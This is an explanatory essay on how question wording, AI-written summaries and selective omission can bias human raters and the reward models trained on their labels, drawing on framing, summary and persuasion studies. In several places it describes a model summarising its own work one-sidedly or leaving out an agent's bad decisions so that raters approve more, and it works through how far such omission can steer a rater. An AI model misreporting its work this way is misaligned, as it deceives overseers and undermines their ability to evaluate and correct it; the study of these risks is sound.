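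Suppose the description favours A by an amount *b*, so that the probability becomes *s*(*d* + *b*). With *b* = 0.5, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 62% when *d* is 0, but only from 95% to 97% when *d* is 3. An effect of this size is realistic, since the 22-percentage-point gap in the meta-analysis of problems like the disease problem corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 in *b* between the two wordings.

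More labels reduce random error but not bias. When *d* is near 0, the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the random error) is about 2/√*n* for *n* labels, which is 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 10,000. The bias is 0.5 in both cases. After 100 labels, a developer might suspect that A's lead was partly luck, but after 10,000 she would be almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

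One response is to add terms for particular raters or queries to the label model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reply to this objection to their criticism of current practice. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the four-step route from queries to a trained agent.) They argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from an answer that depends on the wording, and that extra noise terms make the two harder to distinguish. Also, if every rater sees the same wording, the labels depend only on the sum *d* + *b*, so no statistical model can separate *d* from *b* using those labels alone. For example, a true difference of 0.5 with neutral wording produces the same labels as no difference with *b* = 0.5.

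### When the effect cancels and when the model learns it

A presentation effect does no harm if it raises the value of both options equally. If the wording adds *c* to each, the difference is unchanged, since (*v*A + *c*) − (*v*B + *c*) = *v*A − *v*B. But text that both options share doesn't necessarily affect them equally. A vivid account of the woman's chest scan may favour deletion even if it comes before the options, because only deletion gets rid of the exposed copy.

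An effect tied to position nearly cancels out if the developer shuffles the options. Suppose raters favour whichever option comes first by 0.5. Half of the labels then follow *s*(*d* + 0.5) and half follow *s*(*d* − 0.5). If *d* is 0, the average is 50%, as it should be. If *d* is 3, the average is 94.7%, so the developer would estimate *d* at 2.9. Shuffling therefore favours neither option, but it makes the developer slightly underestimate large differences.

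The effect of wording does lasting damage when it is correlated with a feature of the scenarios. Suppose a reward model scores an option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and the true weight on deleting exposed data is *w*. If the query writer always describes deletion in a way that adds *b* to its appeal, the reward model will learn a weight of *w* + *b* from the labels. It will apply the extra *b* wherever deletion is an option, including in cases that nobody has described to a rater. If the favourable wording were spread across options at random, it would mostly add noise.

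*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about label shifts caused by the raters' own condition. Neural networks often tolerate many random errors in their training labels, but standard training does not remove errors that all favor the same direction. In the paper's example, the share choosing an option rises from 50% to 53%, a shift of only about 0.12 on the scale of *d*. Training an agent against the reward model can then make the bias more visible.

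The best-documented case is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to prefer longer answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the labels. But length is partly a matter of content, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections for length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Apparently raters preferred some longer answers for their content, and the corrections removed that preference too.

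Raters in AI training may respond to wording as people in framing experiments do. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and found 281 cases in which one person had rated both requests in a pair. In 16.7% of these cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

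This shows that the ratings are inconsistent, but wording biases a reward model only if it moves most people's ratings in the same direction. Some of the inconsistency has nothing to do with wording. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues did find that less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and that excluding them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But this compares people rather than wordings, and it may partly reflect the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The framing experiments are still better evidence that wording shifts people's judgments in the same direction.

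### Close questions and active query selection

Active query selection needs a measure of how informative a label would be. For the label model, a standard measure is the label's *Fisher information* about *d*, which equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rater chooses A. It is highest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when the answer is almost certain. But *p*(1 − *p*) is also the slope of the logistic function, so a small wording effect *b* changes the share choosing A by about *b* × *p*(1 − *p*). The queries with the most informative labels are therefore also the most sensitive to wording.

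| *d* | Share choosing A | Information in a label | Share choosing A if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 97% |

Methods for training language models use this measure. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses comparisons by the Fisher information they would add. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an informative comparison also needs a large contrast between the options' features. So the ideal query offers two very different options that are nearly equal in overall value. The folder case is an example, since protecting someone's data conflicts with leaving her property alone.

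Choosing close queries doesn't always make the learned values worse. If *b* is 0.5 in every query, the estimate of *d* will be 0.5 too high whether the queries are close or lopsided. If *d* is 3, the reward model still ranks the options correctly, but if B is better by 0.2, the same error makes A look better.

Selection makes the error itself larger when *b* varies between queries. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much raters value protecting a stranger's data, and already knows the value of everything else in her queries. In half of them, *d* is 0 and the wording favours protection by 0.5. In the other half, *d* is 3 and the wording disfavours protection by 0.5. The presentation effects average zero, but the close queries carry more information and so get more weight in the fit, which makes her estimate about 0.33 too high. If active selection keeps only the close queries, the error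 grows to 0.5. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that when language models stand in for human raters, biases that balance out over an ordinary sample of comparisons may no longer do so once an algorithm selects the comparisons.

But a question that is close for the reward model may not be close for the rater. The reward model may put A at 50% because it gives equal weight to *d* being 3 and *d* being −3. A rater with either value would have a clear preference, and a *b* of 0.5 would change her chance of choosing A by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Her answer would also probably settle which value is correct.

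Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, look for queries of this kind. Their method maximises *mutual information*, the amount that an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences. This has two parts:

*I* = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer, given the user's preferences).

*H* measures how unpredictable something is. The first term is largest when the model's prediction is 50%, and the second is smallest when the user is sure. Their method also assumes that people answer unreliably when two items are almost identical or have too little in common, so it chooses pairs that are moderately far apart. ReQueST, the method for inventing hypothetical behaviour described earlier, has a related safeguard. Reddy and colleagues look for uncertain cases by measuring how far the predictions of the reward model's copies are from their average,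 which is zero if every copy predicts 50%.

Such methods probably protect best at the start of training, when the model knows little about the raters. As it learns their clear preferences, a growing share of the cases it still can't predict are ones the raters also find hard. The model can't just avoid these cases. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that recovering someone's preferences exactly requires decisions arbitrarily close to the point where she would switch from one option to the other, and those are probably the hardest for her to make.

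Unsteady preferences can also remove the advantage of actively selecting queries over choosing them at random. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates some people who weigh the considerations in a case consistently but make random slips when they respond, and others whose weights change from one case to the next. Active selection still led to more accurate learning than random selection when people made random slips, but it was mostly no better when their weights changed. If wording works by making different considerations stand out in each query, raters will resemble the people with changing weights, and developers who ask close questions will take on the risks for little gain.

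### Changing what raters see, learn and are asked

Wording can also change what *d* measures. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) conjectures that asking raters only which response is better, not which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed queries and measured the result.

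Their participants compared short paths of a delivery van on a grid. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. A developer can assume that people judge such paths by *partial return*, the points collected along the path, or by *regret*, how far the van's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. These measures can rank two paths differently. For example, a path that collects a coin while leading away from the destination may have a higher partial return but also higher regret than one that heads straight there.

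Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the rules of the game, then tried to make their labels fit either the partial return assumption or the regret assumption. In the first experiment, they showed each path's partial return or regret beside it without telling people to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two and choose by it, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups each read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

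The table shows the percentage of labels that the intended rule predicted, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Rule taught | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Rule taught, then used in a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
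| Question reworded | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Rewording the question moved labels about 10 percentage points towards partial return but had no clear effect for regret, perhaps because people already judged largely by regret. The groups were small, and the significance tests treated several hundred labels as independent, although labels from the same person aren't. The evidence that the question had an effect is therefore weaker than the *p*-value of 0.016 suggests.

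A follow-up with random tunnels on the grid shows how hard it is to predict a question's effect. The researchers asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to steer them towards a third rule, which adds a path's prospects to its points. Instead, their labels moved significantly towards regret.

The researchers then fitted reward models to many subsets of the labels and counted how often the resulting agent played almost perfectly. Displaying the scores generally raised that share for both rules. Rewording the question did too, even for regret, where it had hardly changed the labels. Teaching regret also helped, but teaching partial return led to poor agents, even though people followed the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the labels lacking comparisons that the reward model needed, in which one path ends early. Adding 50 artificial labels of that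 kind improved the results.

The researchers present these interventions as a way to improve training. They say the interventions change how people express their values without changing the values themselves, so that the labels match what the algorithm assumes. This claim is reasonable in the game, because the researchers set the points and could check whether an agent earned them. But there is no known score for the unsecured folder to check a learned reward against, and there the same techniques could just as well make labels fit a mistaken assumption.

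Participants' opinions of the rules they were taught give some reason to worry. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught to judge by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those taught regret rated theirs at 6.3. Yet each rule predicted about 75% of the labels from the people who had learned it. A developer who saw only the labels couldn't tell that one group had doubts about its rule.

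### Queries written by machines

People wrote the questions in these experiments. Machines have been able to produce the scenarios for some time, and language models now write the questions too.

In ReQueST (Reddy et al., 2019), users label simulated behaviour rather than prose, so there is little wording to influence them, but the choice of cases still matters.

Language models removed the need for a simulator. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write each query from a description of the subject and the conversation so far. Depending on the condition, the query was an edge case to judge, a yes-or-no question or an open question. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles a participant would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. After five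 minutes of queries, GPT-4 predicted each participant's answers to new cases.

The model predicted participants' preferences better after a conversation than without one, and in most comparisons better than when participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in every subject, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People's own accounts could be unreliable. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The concrete case brought out something the participant's description had missed, which is a good reason to let a machine suggest cases.

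But the details also came from GPT-4. One of its questions was whether stealing bread to feed a starving child is ethical, and the participant said yes, because it would help a child in need. The participant might have answered differently if the question had been about a hungry adult.

To check whether the conversations had changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the share of participants who answered yes to each test case after talking to GPT-4 with the share among those who had written a paragraph. They saw no shift. This is some evidence against a lasting influence on the group, but the comparison could miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. It also provides little information about *b*, because everyone saw the same test cases, and a question can influence its own answer without affecting later judgments.

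Some later systems give the language model more control over the process:

- In *PrefDisco* (2025), the model decides at each turn whether to ask about another attribute, such as how much jargon the user wants, or to stop and answer.
- *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes instructions for a model to summarise a conversation as a preference profile. A second prompt tells a model to tailor its answer using only the preferences stated there.
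- In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model reads example scenarios, such as a kitchen robot's possible actions, and questions the user about them. It decides when it has heard enough, up to a limit, and then turns the conversation into rules.

In systems like these, a presentation effect can reach the agent without passing through a reward model. Suppose the language model describes one spill in the kitchen as a danger to a toddler, and the user says that the robot should always clean up first. The system might record "cleaning comes before other tasks" as a rule, even if the language model's objective doesn't favor any particular answer. One badly worded question would hardly matter among 10,000 labels from varied queries, but a profile based on a few turns with one person has too few other answers to offset it. Unlike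 a learned weight, a written rule is something the user can read and object to, but only if somebody shows it to her.

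## Do AI-written summaries change what readers decide?

AI-written summaries can change what people think of a product or a policy, especially when people read the summary first. But the largest reported effect comes from summaries that researchers selected for misrepresenting their source. The three main experiments in this section all used distorted or one-sided summaries, so they don't show how much an ordinary, fairly accurate summary would change a reader's opinion.

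### How often summaries change the tone of a source

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 26.42% of summaries got a different label from the original.

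An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86%. The figures differ because the earlier version covered only GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini, while the published version adds Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the label of about 27% of reviews and 44% of interviews. Adding their results to the earlier ones gives exactly the published average. All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards. But the two added models are newer than the rest and did worst on the interviews, so we can't assume that the problem shrinks with each generation.

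Some of these changes may be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If GPT-4o-mini made independent errors on the original and the summary, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even when the tone was the same. That is roughly the rate of change they report for both Llama models on the reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because a summary repeats much of its source, so fewer than 15% of such pairs should get different labels by mistake.

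A changed label can also reflect a sensible summary. One customer liked a tablet's wallpapers and apps, complained about its storage, battery and speakers, and ended his review by saying he was returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. Many shoppers would probably call the summary fair. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that some changes in tone are reasonable editorial judgment, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that people can't write summaries at the scale at which companies use models, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. This reply is more convincing for a shopping site than for an AI developer, who could pay people to write at least some preference queries.

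The table shows the direction of the changes for the reviews, calculated from the breakdown in the earlier version.

| Model | Summary more positive | Summary more negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

For every model, the most common change was from positive to neutral. So these models did not make reviews sound better overall, and Phi-3-mini often made them sound worse.

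AI summaries on TripAdvisor, by contrast, seem to be more positive than customer reviews. In *Soft Deception by Design*, presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the site's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. They scored the tone of each text from −1 to +1 with VADER, a standard program for measuring sentiment. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and reached about 0.45 for low-quality hotels.

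This comparison may exaggerate the bias because it sets one text's score against the average of many. Suppose 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the other 15% score −0.6. The average is about 0.72, but a summary that describes the majority's praise and briefly mentions the complaints could easily score above 0.9 without misleading anybody. In his conference comments, *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) also asked whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. He thought one dataset and one summarising system were too little to show that AI always amplifies praise. The results of Alessa and colleagues support his caution.

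### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change in tone affects decisions. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university's article and the paper both describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 60%.

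Alessa and colleagues explain in their reply to a peer reviewer that they measured this effect using summaries in which the model had changed a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the breakdown for the four earlier models, only about 4% of review summaries did this. If each of those raised purchases by 32 percentage points and no other summary had any effect, AI summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 points overall. Summaries that make a review sound worse would reduce this figure, and they were at least as common for most of the models.

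The reported statistics also overstate how certain this result is. The chi-squared value of 78 can't come from 70 people who each gave one answer, because the maximum would then be 70. The test must have treated several answers from each person as if they came from different people. Still, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the distorted summary, and the analysis of that result did account for repeated answers.

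The experiment shows that readers act on a summary's tone even when the tone is wrong. They had no way to know it was wrong, so the effect is expected, but its size is useful to know. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* links the result to a 60% "hallucination rate", which it wrongly describes as the rate on questions about the products. The figure comes from a different task, in which models had to say whether political news items from after their training were true.

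### Attempts to keep summaries balanced

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to reduce the problems they found, including false answers about news. In summaries, they measured changes in tone and too much attention to the beginning of the source. To measure the second problem, they split each source into thirds and scored how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. This happened in 10.12% of summaries across the six models.

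The table gives their main results for one model, Llama-3-8B, on the Amazon reviews. Coverage is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source.

| Method | Coverage | Favours the beginning | Tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust randomness while writing | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
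| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Tell the model to avoid bias | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Every method improved coverage, but none reduced changes in tone by as much as one percentage point, and all of them increased the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the text. Telling the model not to leave out any part of the text or alter its sentiment more than tripled that share, and reduced changes in tone on the news interviews only from 21.9% to 21.0%.

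The best result for tone came from making negative words less likely. This is dangerous if raters need to hear about an agent's mistakes, and the improvement was about nine reviews in a thousand, which could be chance. The measure of whether summaries favour the beginning of a review is also questionable. Summarising each third separately gives every part the same space, yet it doubled the share of summaries counted as favouring the first third. Perhaps this is because reviews tend to open with the product and a general verdict, which any summary will resemble.

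### One-sided summaries of search results

Search engines increasingly put an AI summary above their results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the page's twelve results, with instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

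The summary contained only information that was already in the results, so the experiment tests what happens when an AI selects and repeats one side of the evidence. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of each kind of summary compared with a page that had no summary.

| | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 | −0.21 |
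| Policy support | 0.04 | −0.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries moved all three outcomes towards the side they presented. The effect was statistically significant for all three when the summaries were about harms, but only for attitudes when they were about benefits. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant. The effects on attitudes are about as large as the average effect of vivid wording, and roughly half as large as the framing effect in replications of the disease problem.

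Putting the summary at the top instead of in the middle had a smaller effect. It strengthened the shift in attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the result for harms was statistically significant by itself. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support.

Summaries about benefits had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic. This fits the idea that people are more open to influence from a description when a case is unfamiliar, but summaries about harms did not show the same pattern. If anything, they affected intentions more among people who knew the topic better. People who trusted AI were also more easily influenced on several measures. Participants reported their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary could have affected those answers too.

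Participants couldn't click on any result, the websites were invented, and most people finished the study in under five minutes. Someone who searches because she wants an answer might read more carefully. But the one-sided summary swayed participants even though the same page contained the other side of the argument.

### When the summary and the reviews disagree

A reader who sees both a summary and its source may correct for a bad summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 people and four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description, as if buying for a friend. They then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

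The reviews were real, and either all positive or all negative. The researchers created opposite versions of each Amazon summary by hand, for example by changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use". Each participant saw four products, one for each combination of positive or negative summary and positive or negative reviews, so the summary contradicted the reviews for two of the products.

On average, the summary moved people's ratings 0.64 points in the direction it leaned. The effect depended heavily on tone and order. The table shows the shifts the researchers' statistical model implies for someone whose initial rating was average.

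| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries may have had a larger effect than positive ones because sellers write their descriptions to make products sound good. Somebody who already rates a product four out of five can go up by one point but down by three. If that explains the difference, the result doesn't show that people generally give more weight to an AI's criticism than to its praise.

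When the summary conflicted with the reviews, people sided with the reviews, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to side with the summary. A conflict added about 0.67 points to the shift that followed the reviews, and only 0.08 points to the shift that followed the summary. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, but the summary had much less influence when people read it second.

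Several participants said that they trusted people more than AI, but the reviews were also more detailed. One negative review of the camera came from a photographer who had to refund a client because her shutter jammed mid-shoot. The negative summary listed many faults, but its only remark on reliability was that customers were disappointed and the camera didn't work properly. Such details might explain why the reviews influenced participants more, and a human editor's summary might also have had less influence than the reviews.

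Participants also ranked the sources by how much they had helped. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. Wang and colleagues call this *unrecognised reliance*. Participants made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. The researchers suggest that making people more sceptical of AI won't help if they are already sceptical and still don't notice its influence.

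The researchers' evidence for this is weaker than the rest of the study, because they hadn't planned the analysis in advance and it compares two different things, how much each source changed readers' ratings and which source readers called more helpful. Suppose someone reads a negative summary, lowers her rating by two points, then reads four negative reviews and doesn't change it again. By the researchers' measure, the summary had all the influence. But she may have kept the low rating only because the reviews confirmed it, and could reasonably call the reviews more helpful.

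A source can correct a summary only if people read the source. Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research in which Google users clicked on fewer links when an AI summary appeared. They also cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues (2026) on social media discussions, in which AI summaries led people to think that polarised threads were balanced. Readers who already think a thread is balanced have little reason to check it.

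### Telling readers who wrote the summary

One way to make readers more cautious about an AI-written summary is to label it as such. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* (Choi and colleagues, 2026), also presented at the Federal Trade Commission's conference, tested this on 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling platform over nine months. Some users saw no summary of the reviews. The others saw either a balanced summary or one with only positive points. Each summary had a label naming an AI as its author, a label naming a human editor, or no label. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so these buyers had much more at stake than people in an online survey.

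According to Holtz, balanced summaries with the AI label led to more early activity, such as consultations with dealers, but fewer purchases than identical summaries without it. He doubts this is a general effect of labelling, since it appeared in only a couple of the seven groups. Comparing that many groups makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. For example, if a label had no effect and researchers made twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false positive.

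In the related case of persuasive messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels made no such difference. Together, these results give developers little reason to rely on labels. Even if a label makes raters more cautious, it doesn't identify which sentence to doubt, and a rater who distrusts every AI summary equally will also discount the accurate ones.

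### From shoppers to raters

The effect of reading order probably applies to raters as well, because they often see a summary before the source, or see nothing else. In that case nothing plays the part of the customer reviews, which did most of the correcting in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. (When the source is a long record of an agent's work, even a rater who has it may not read it.)

The results for search summaries give a rough idea of how much a one-sided summary could change raters' choices. If half of the raters would choose an option after reading balanced evidence, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would raise that share to about 60%. On the scale used earlier for reward models, this is a *b* of about 0.4. This estimate assumes that raters' choices move as much as attitudes to raw milk did, and that the summary is as one-sided as those GPT-4o was told to write. A developer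 wouldn't normally ask for such a summary, but a model that summarises its own work, or is biased towards one answer, might produce one anyway.

If a summariser makes some scenarios sound too good and others too bad at random, it mostly adds noise to the labels. Quan and Shen report a pattern that would be worse, in which summaries lifted poor hotels by up to about 0.45 and good ones by about 0.2, narrowing the gap between them. If summaries of agents' behaviour did the same, raters would see less difference between a careless agent and a careful one, and more of their choices would be so close that the wording could determine the outcome.

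Raters differ from shoppers in ways that could make their judgments better or worse. A shopper judges a product by her own taste, while a rater may have a rubric to follow. A rater may also read hundreds of summaries by the same model, and could learn its tendencies if she sometimes compared a summary with its source. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters most, because participants took part only briefly and judged a few familiar kinds of product or health topic.

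A summary that changes a judgment can also improve it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered and learned more from summaries than from full texts, and applied what they learned better to related subjects. They also mention that AI-written public health messages have persuaded people more than the original messages from health institutions, though this shows persuasion, not learning. For a rater who would otherwise skim forty pages, a fair summary may well lead to a better label. The three main experiments don't measure this benefit, because they recorded what people thought or would buy, not how well they understood the subject.

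*The Effect of Review Summary* is the only study that comes close to showing what happens to labels, because it looks at the ratings people give after an AI summary appears. It compares reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia before and after one of the platforms introduced an AI summary of reviews. Afterwards, customers on that platform wrote fewer and shorter reviews, and the average rating rose. Reading a favourable summary may have made guests more generous. Guests with complaints may also have stopped writing once they saw their complaint in the summary, which would raise the average rating without changing anyone's opinion.

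## How far can a judgment be steered by leaving things out?

In theory, a writer who never states a falsehood can double the share of behaviours that a careful rater approves, and can get a trusting rater to approve all of them. Experiments suggest that many people are not suspicious enough when information is left out. However, the best evidence comes from studies of games, negotiations and news rather than of raters.

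### Omission, falsehood and compression

Every statement in Version B of the folder scenario is true, but the text never mentions that the agent lacks permission.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides misleading output from language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through emphasis or implication. Omission and distortion often go together, because a writer who stresses one side usually has to drop some of the other.

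Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone can't be the fault. Ordinary compression drops facts that wouldn't change the rater's answer, or drops facts without regard to which answer they support. Selective omission drops relevant facts because of the answer they support, or at least in a way that depends on it. Survey researchers make a similar distinction between people skipping a question at random, which makes the result less precise, and people skipping it because their answer would be embarrassing, which biases the result.

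Suppose an agent made 20 important decisions, five of them bad, and a summary has room for four. If the writer picks four at random, an average of one will be bad, which matches the proportion in the full record. But about 28% of such summaries will mention no bad decisions, and a writer who picks only good decisions will produce a summary like that every time. A rater who sees just one summary with no bad decisions therefore can't tell whether the writer chose at random or selectively. Over many summaries, random omissions even out, but selective ones keep making the agent look better than its record.

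Choosing facts because they support one answer can also help the reader. A writer might report all five of an agent's bad decisions and none of its good ones, because the bad ones settle whether the agent is safe to use. This doesn't mislead readers as long as they know they are reading a list of faults and don't take it for a typical sample.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have argued that hiding bad news should fail. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can report or conceal each fact he knows about his product but can't misreport any. The buyer knows that he earns a commission, so she assumes that anything he withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

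To see why, suppose that agents score 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 on a safety test, with each score equally common, and that each developer can publish its agent's score or withhold it.

1. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average, 60. Developers with an 80 or a 100 would therefore publish.
2. Silence now means 20, 40 or 60, with an average of 40, so developers with a 60 publish too.
3. Silence now means 20 or 40, with an average of 30, so developers with a 40 publish.
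4. Only agents with a score of 20 are left, and buyers can work out their score from the silence.

Milgrom's result assumes that communication takes no time or money and that the buyer notices when the salesman withholds something. She must also know which way he wants to influence her, and reason through the steps. All of these conditions may fail when a rater reads an AI-written description. Each extra fact takes up her time, so a short text isn't a sign of concealment. She may not know that anyone looked at the permissions, in which case she can't notice that the writer left them out. She may not know which answer the text is slanted towards, if any. The result also assumes that the salesman doesn't misreport facts, but language models do make false statements.

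The argument fails if readers are unsure what the writer knows, even if they are perfectly rational. Suppose that half of all agents would pass a safety test, and that developers test 60% of them and publish the passes but not the failures. The agents with no published result are then all the unsafe ones and the 40% of safe ones that nobody tested, so the probability that such an agent is safe is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Silence is weaker evidence of bad news when writers have something to report less often, so this probability would be zero if developers tested every agent and 44% if they tested only 20%.

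People also seem to be less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they got no repeated feedback. Raters usually get no such feedback, because nobody tells them what a description left out.

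### Steering a reader who knows the rule

A reader may know exactly how the writer decides what to report and still be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction. He chooses in advance whom to question and which tests to order, and he must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows what he chose and why. He can still get her to convict 60% of defendants, although both know that only 30% are guilty.

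Suppose, using the same numbers, that a rater knows 30% of an agent's behaviours are acceptable, and approves a behaviour if she is at least 50% confident it is acceptable. With no report she would reject everything, and with full reports she would approve only the acceptable 30%.

Now suppose the writer reports problems in only four out of every seven unacceptable behaviours, and the rater knows this rule. Of 100 behaviours, 40 have a reported problem, and she rejects them. The remaining 60 have clean reports, but 30 are acceptable and 30 are unacceptable behaviours whose problems the writer left out. After a clean report, she is exactly 50% confident that the behaviour is acceptable, so she approves all 60.

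The writer can't do better against this rater. A rational reader's confidence, averaged over all the reports she might receive, must equal the confidence she started with, which here is 30%. If she approves a share *q* of behaviours with at least 50% confidence in each, then 0.5*q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 60%. More generally, if *m* is the share of acceptable behaviours and *t* is the confidence she requires, the limit is *m*/*t* as long as *m* is below *t*. A rater who required 90% confidence would approve at most a third of behaviours, barely more than under full reporting. Requiring high confidence therefore protects her far better than knowing the writer's rule does.

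| What the writer reports | What the rater assumes | Approved, out of 100 | Unacceptable among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem | The rule | 30 | 0 |
| Problems in 4 of 7 bad cases | The rule | 60 | 30 |
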